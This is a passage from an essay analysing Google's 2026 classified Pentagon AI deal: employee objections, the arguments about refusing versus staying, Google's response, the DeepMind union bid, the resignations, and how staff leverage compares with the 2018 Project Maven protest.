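The employees' claim about harm is the easiest to accept, because they only had to show that some classified work would probably be harmful, not that most of it is. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but wrote that their concern "extends beyond" these, according to Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026). People disagree about some possible examples, such as the strikes on boats off Venezuela. But the employees also warned that AI systems make mistakes, and nobody would defend bombing a family because a model left them out of a summary.

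The employees are almost certainly right that Google can't see or stop harmful uses if the Pentagon runs Gemini on isolated hardware, just as Anthropic couldn't with Claude. Their argument is weaker if Google's own cleared staff run the machines.

Whether a company has this access depends partly on the contract. It could insist on running the classified data centre itself, or on giving independent inspectors access to the logs. The lack of access is therefore a stronger reason to refuse this deal than to refuse every classified deal. Turner thought "no classified contracts" was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed the letter because he considered that line better than none. His own proposal would have allowed some classified work under supervision.

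Better information about classified work would have helped the employees only if Google's leaders were willing to act on it. Turner's campaign began in January over Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers killed two people. Employees knew about those sales and had petitioned against them, but Google kept selling the services.

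Refusing classified work would not guarantee that Google took no part in harm. The Pentagon would still have Gemini on its unclassified portal, where someone could use it to analyse phone records bought from a data broker. It could also run Gemma, Google's family of smaller open-weight models, on an isolated network. But refusal would keep Google's best models off the networks where the military plans operations, which is most of what the employees wanted.

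A guarantee is a very demanding standard for any supplier. Google can't guarantee that no customer will use its email service to plan a murder, and nobody thinks it should close the service. The employees' case is stronger if they drop that standard and argue that the possible harms are unusually serious, that the customer has refused firm limits and that Google has no good way to check. Those are sensible reasons to turn down a customer even if most of its work is harmless.

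### Whether refusal would only change the supplier

By the end of February, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. If Google had refused in April, the military could have given the same tasks to ChatGPT or Grok. Someone who cares only about results could conclude that refusing would have cost Google money without protecting anyone.

The employees were also concerned with Google's own part in any harm. A pharmacist can refuse to sell poison to someone who plans a murder, even if the shop next door will sell it. Google's case is less clear because the Pentagon is a huge organisation that needs Gemini mostly for ordinary work, though Google may have reason to expect a small amount of misuse. Most people would want to know how often Gemini would be misused, how bad the misuse would be and whether the Pentagon would let anyone check.

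Another objection is that a complete refusal would end Google's help with defensive work, such as protecting military networks from hackers or translating intercepted warnings of an attack. That would be a real loss, and the employees' demand made no exception for such work. But this objection is hard to combine with the one about other suppliers, because if ChatGPT can easily replace Gemini, it can do the defensive work too.

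Suppose the Pentagon would use Gemini for 500 classified projects, of which 490 are useful and ten seriously harmful. If other companies' models could take over 90 percent of each kind, Google's refusal would prevent one harmful project and lose 49 useful ones. If they could take over only half, it would prevent five and lose 245. Either way, refusing loses 49 useful projects for each harmful one it prevents, so whether it is right depends mainly on whether one harmful project does more harm than 49 useful ones do good, not on how easily the Pentagon can replace Gemini.

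That reasoning assumes other models could replace Gemini equally well in both kinds of work, which may be false. Almost any capable model can sort phone records, but finding an obscure flaw in a military computer system may take the best one available. If Gemini were the best model for such defensive work, the military would lose more from a refusal than the example suggests. But a refusal by Google might have encouraged other companies to ask for firmer limits. Turner thinks it would have changed the whole industry's attitude, though this seems optimistic because two competitors had already signed up.

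### Google's answer

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to staff in a memo on 28 April. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). He also wrote that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

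Walker supported what he called a consensus that current AI is not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He didn't confirm that the contract existed, and Miller notes that he didn't say which safeguards applied to it or how anyone would check them. Google's spokespeople told the press much the same and added that other leading companies were doing similar work.

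Most of this does not answer the employees, who had asked Google to refuse classified work, not all military work. Google's long history with defence departments is therefore beside the point. The argument about democracies is more relevant, because some of the work that protects a democracy has to be secret. Walker could have built a good case on it by describing the defensive work Google expected to do and explaining why that was worth the risk. But nothing reported from the memo addresses the employees' main worry, that Google would not know if the Pentagon ignored the consensus.

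Google also handled the announcement badly. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff still didn't know about the deal in early May, because the company had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. Turner learned of the signing at 11:45 p.m. through a group on the messaging app Signal. Some secrecy is unavoidable in classified work, but Google had already confirmed the amendment to reporters by the time Walker's memo became public, so it could have told its employees too.

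In October, Google told the BBC that employees have channels for raising concerns, according to EconoTimes. Turner used those channels about as fully as anyone could, but senior policy staff never gave him a decision on his proposal.

### The case for staying

People who disagree with their employer often stay because they hope to influence its later decisions. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has made this argument about himself. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, which would work without relying on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" (quoted by Turner) when safety questions came up.

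This argument has some merit. If every employee with doubts resigned, those who remained would have fewer doubts, and Google's next military contract could be worse. Employees can also object to a project before it becomes public. Google withdrew from the drone swarm contest in February after an ethics review, which suggests that internal objections sometimes work.

Turner replied "What steering?" to colleagues who wanted to stay and steer. He argues that the classified deal may have been the clearest test Gemini's developers will ever face, and that their influence did not produce a single binding limit. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks any such influence can't have been large because Google's terms were close to the worst Turner had imagined.

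The missing limits are decent evidence, though the Pentagon was refusing firm limits to almost everyone. OpenAI's February deal led to staff protests, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation, Nolan reported. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and within days OpenAI had published a stronger surveillance clause with a binding "shall not". Public anger and lost customers seem to have achieved more at OpenAI than private persuasion did at Google.

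Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, tried staying for a while. On 28 April he posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his job and wondered how he was supposed to work that day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He later wrote an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, which Turner cites as reaching the same conclusion he did. The title is a fair reply to Hassabis, because employees who trust a leader still cannot check what he argued for in a meeting, and their trust is worth less if he loses influence or leaves.

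Critics of the deal had relied most on Hassabis and Dean, and within four months of the signing both had given up much of their say over Gemini. In August, Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and Dean left Google after 27 years, Fortune (2026) reported. Some employees saw the changes as a further loss of independence for DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

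### The union vote in Britain

In early May, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Only CWU members voted, although some coverage made it sound as if the whole laboratory had. People who join a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the result shows little about the opinions of the roughly 1,000 staff whom the unions hoped to represent.

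The workers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also asked it to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They gave managers ten working days to recognise the unions or accept mediation, and planned to start the legal process to compel recognition if managers did neither. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

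Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise, which was accurate if Google meant a vote of all the staff concerned. It added that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees". At the time, neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

Even if the unions won compulsory recognition, they could not make Google negotiate over who its customers are, because in Britain such recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to include more. The right to refuse a project is probably the demand best suited to a union, because it concerns what an employer can require of its staff. It would spare individuals from work they think is wrong, but Google could give the work to somebody else. It would also be hard to apply to Gemini, since an engineer who makes the model better at reading long documents improves it for both hospitals and targeting teams.

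### Who left, and why

Turner left on 9 June. He later wrote that he "just couldn't do any more work" once Google had signed the deal, and that he had not joined another AI company. He thinks people who signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, as Dean and Hassabis both did, have three honest choices: explain how staying is consistent with it, say they no longer stand by it, or quit.

René Mayrhofer, a senior Android security engineer who joined Google in 2017, sent his farewell note on 18 May. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* quotes his view that the government's idea of a "lawful purpose" had repeatedly violated international law. He is a pacifist who refuses to work for militaries engaged in offensive war, and he also objected to Google's retreat from its climate goals. He acknowledged that, unlike many colleagues, he didn't depend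 on Google for money, because he is also a professor in Austria.

Kirsch resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not meaningful or sufficient for using AI safely in military and classified settings, EconoTimes reported. The BBC also found that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped working the day after the deal became public and used sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October. Her objections had begun with Google's Nimbus contract with Israel. She had been using AI to make electricity grids more efficient, work she came to describe as "building the nice face of the devil", according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Her resignation letter said that the race to deploy AI agents in today's society would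 "definitely be a net evil", Biddle reported.

The four did not all want the same thing from Google. Turner would have accepted military work with binding limits and proper oversight, and Kirsch's complaint to the BBC was also about oversight. Better contract terms might have kept one or both of them. Mayrhofer and Liguori objected to much more than the terms, so Google could probably have satisfied them only by giving up most of its military business.

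Dean, by contrast, has not publicly connected his departure to the deal. He left to found a company that plans to automate scientific and engineering experiments, which is reason enough to leave. Turner welcomed the news as consistent with Dean's pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. Dean stayed for more than three months after the signing, but this is only weak evidence against a link because someone leading a project as large as Gemini might need that long to arrange an exit.

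### Why staff had more power in 2018

Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after more than 4,600 employees signed a petition and some resigned. The 2026 letter had about a thousand signatures at its highest reported count. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the signers made up more than 5 percent of the workforce in 2018 and about half of one percent in 2026.

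The low number doesn't necessarily mean that staff minded less, because many of them didn't know about the letter. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that this was partly because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. In 2018 employees also had a specific project to discuss, whereas in 2026 many heard of the deal only from the news.

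Employees could also find new jobs more easily in 2018. Technology companies were competing for engineers, so employees could put pressure on them by threatening to resign. By 2026, after years of layoffs, companies were moving money from staff to AI. Laura Nolan said managers think AI "may even be able to replace engineers". Employees who expect more layoffs have a good reason not to sign a public letter.

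Google also had more to lose by refusing than it did with Maven. The Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, and Google could leave by not renewing it. The 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million and could also lead to sales of classified computing. The government had just punished Anthropic for holding out, and Google's rivals were ready to take the work. Scott Kupor, a senior official in the Trump administration, publicly noted Google's "very different response" this time, according to Miller.

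A few leading researchers, however, probably had more power in 2026 than anyone did in 2018. Turner based his plan on this idea, thinking that Pichai could ignore a hundred engineers but not Dean. He wanted to rely on one person because Google could break up a larger group by offering some members big bonuses to stay. When the changes involving Hassabis and Dean became public in August, Alphabet's shares fell by around 5 percent, Fortune reported. At Breese's valuation of about $3.5 trillion for the company, that is roughly $175 billion, or more than 800 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract.

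The fall in the share price suggests that Pichai would have struggled to dismiss a joint threat from Hassabis and Dean in April. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, however, and Hassabis's change of role may have worried investors more than Dean's exit. No public evidence shows that either man made such a threat.

Ordinary staff did win a concession in November, when DeepMind researchers protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). A Google executive also told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it, Breese reported. Liguori had already been speaking publicly for about two weeks, at the risk of a lawsuit.
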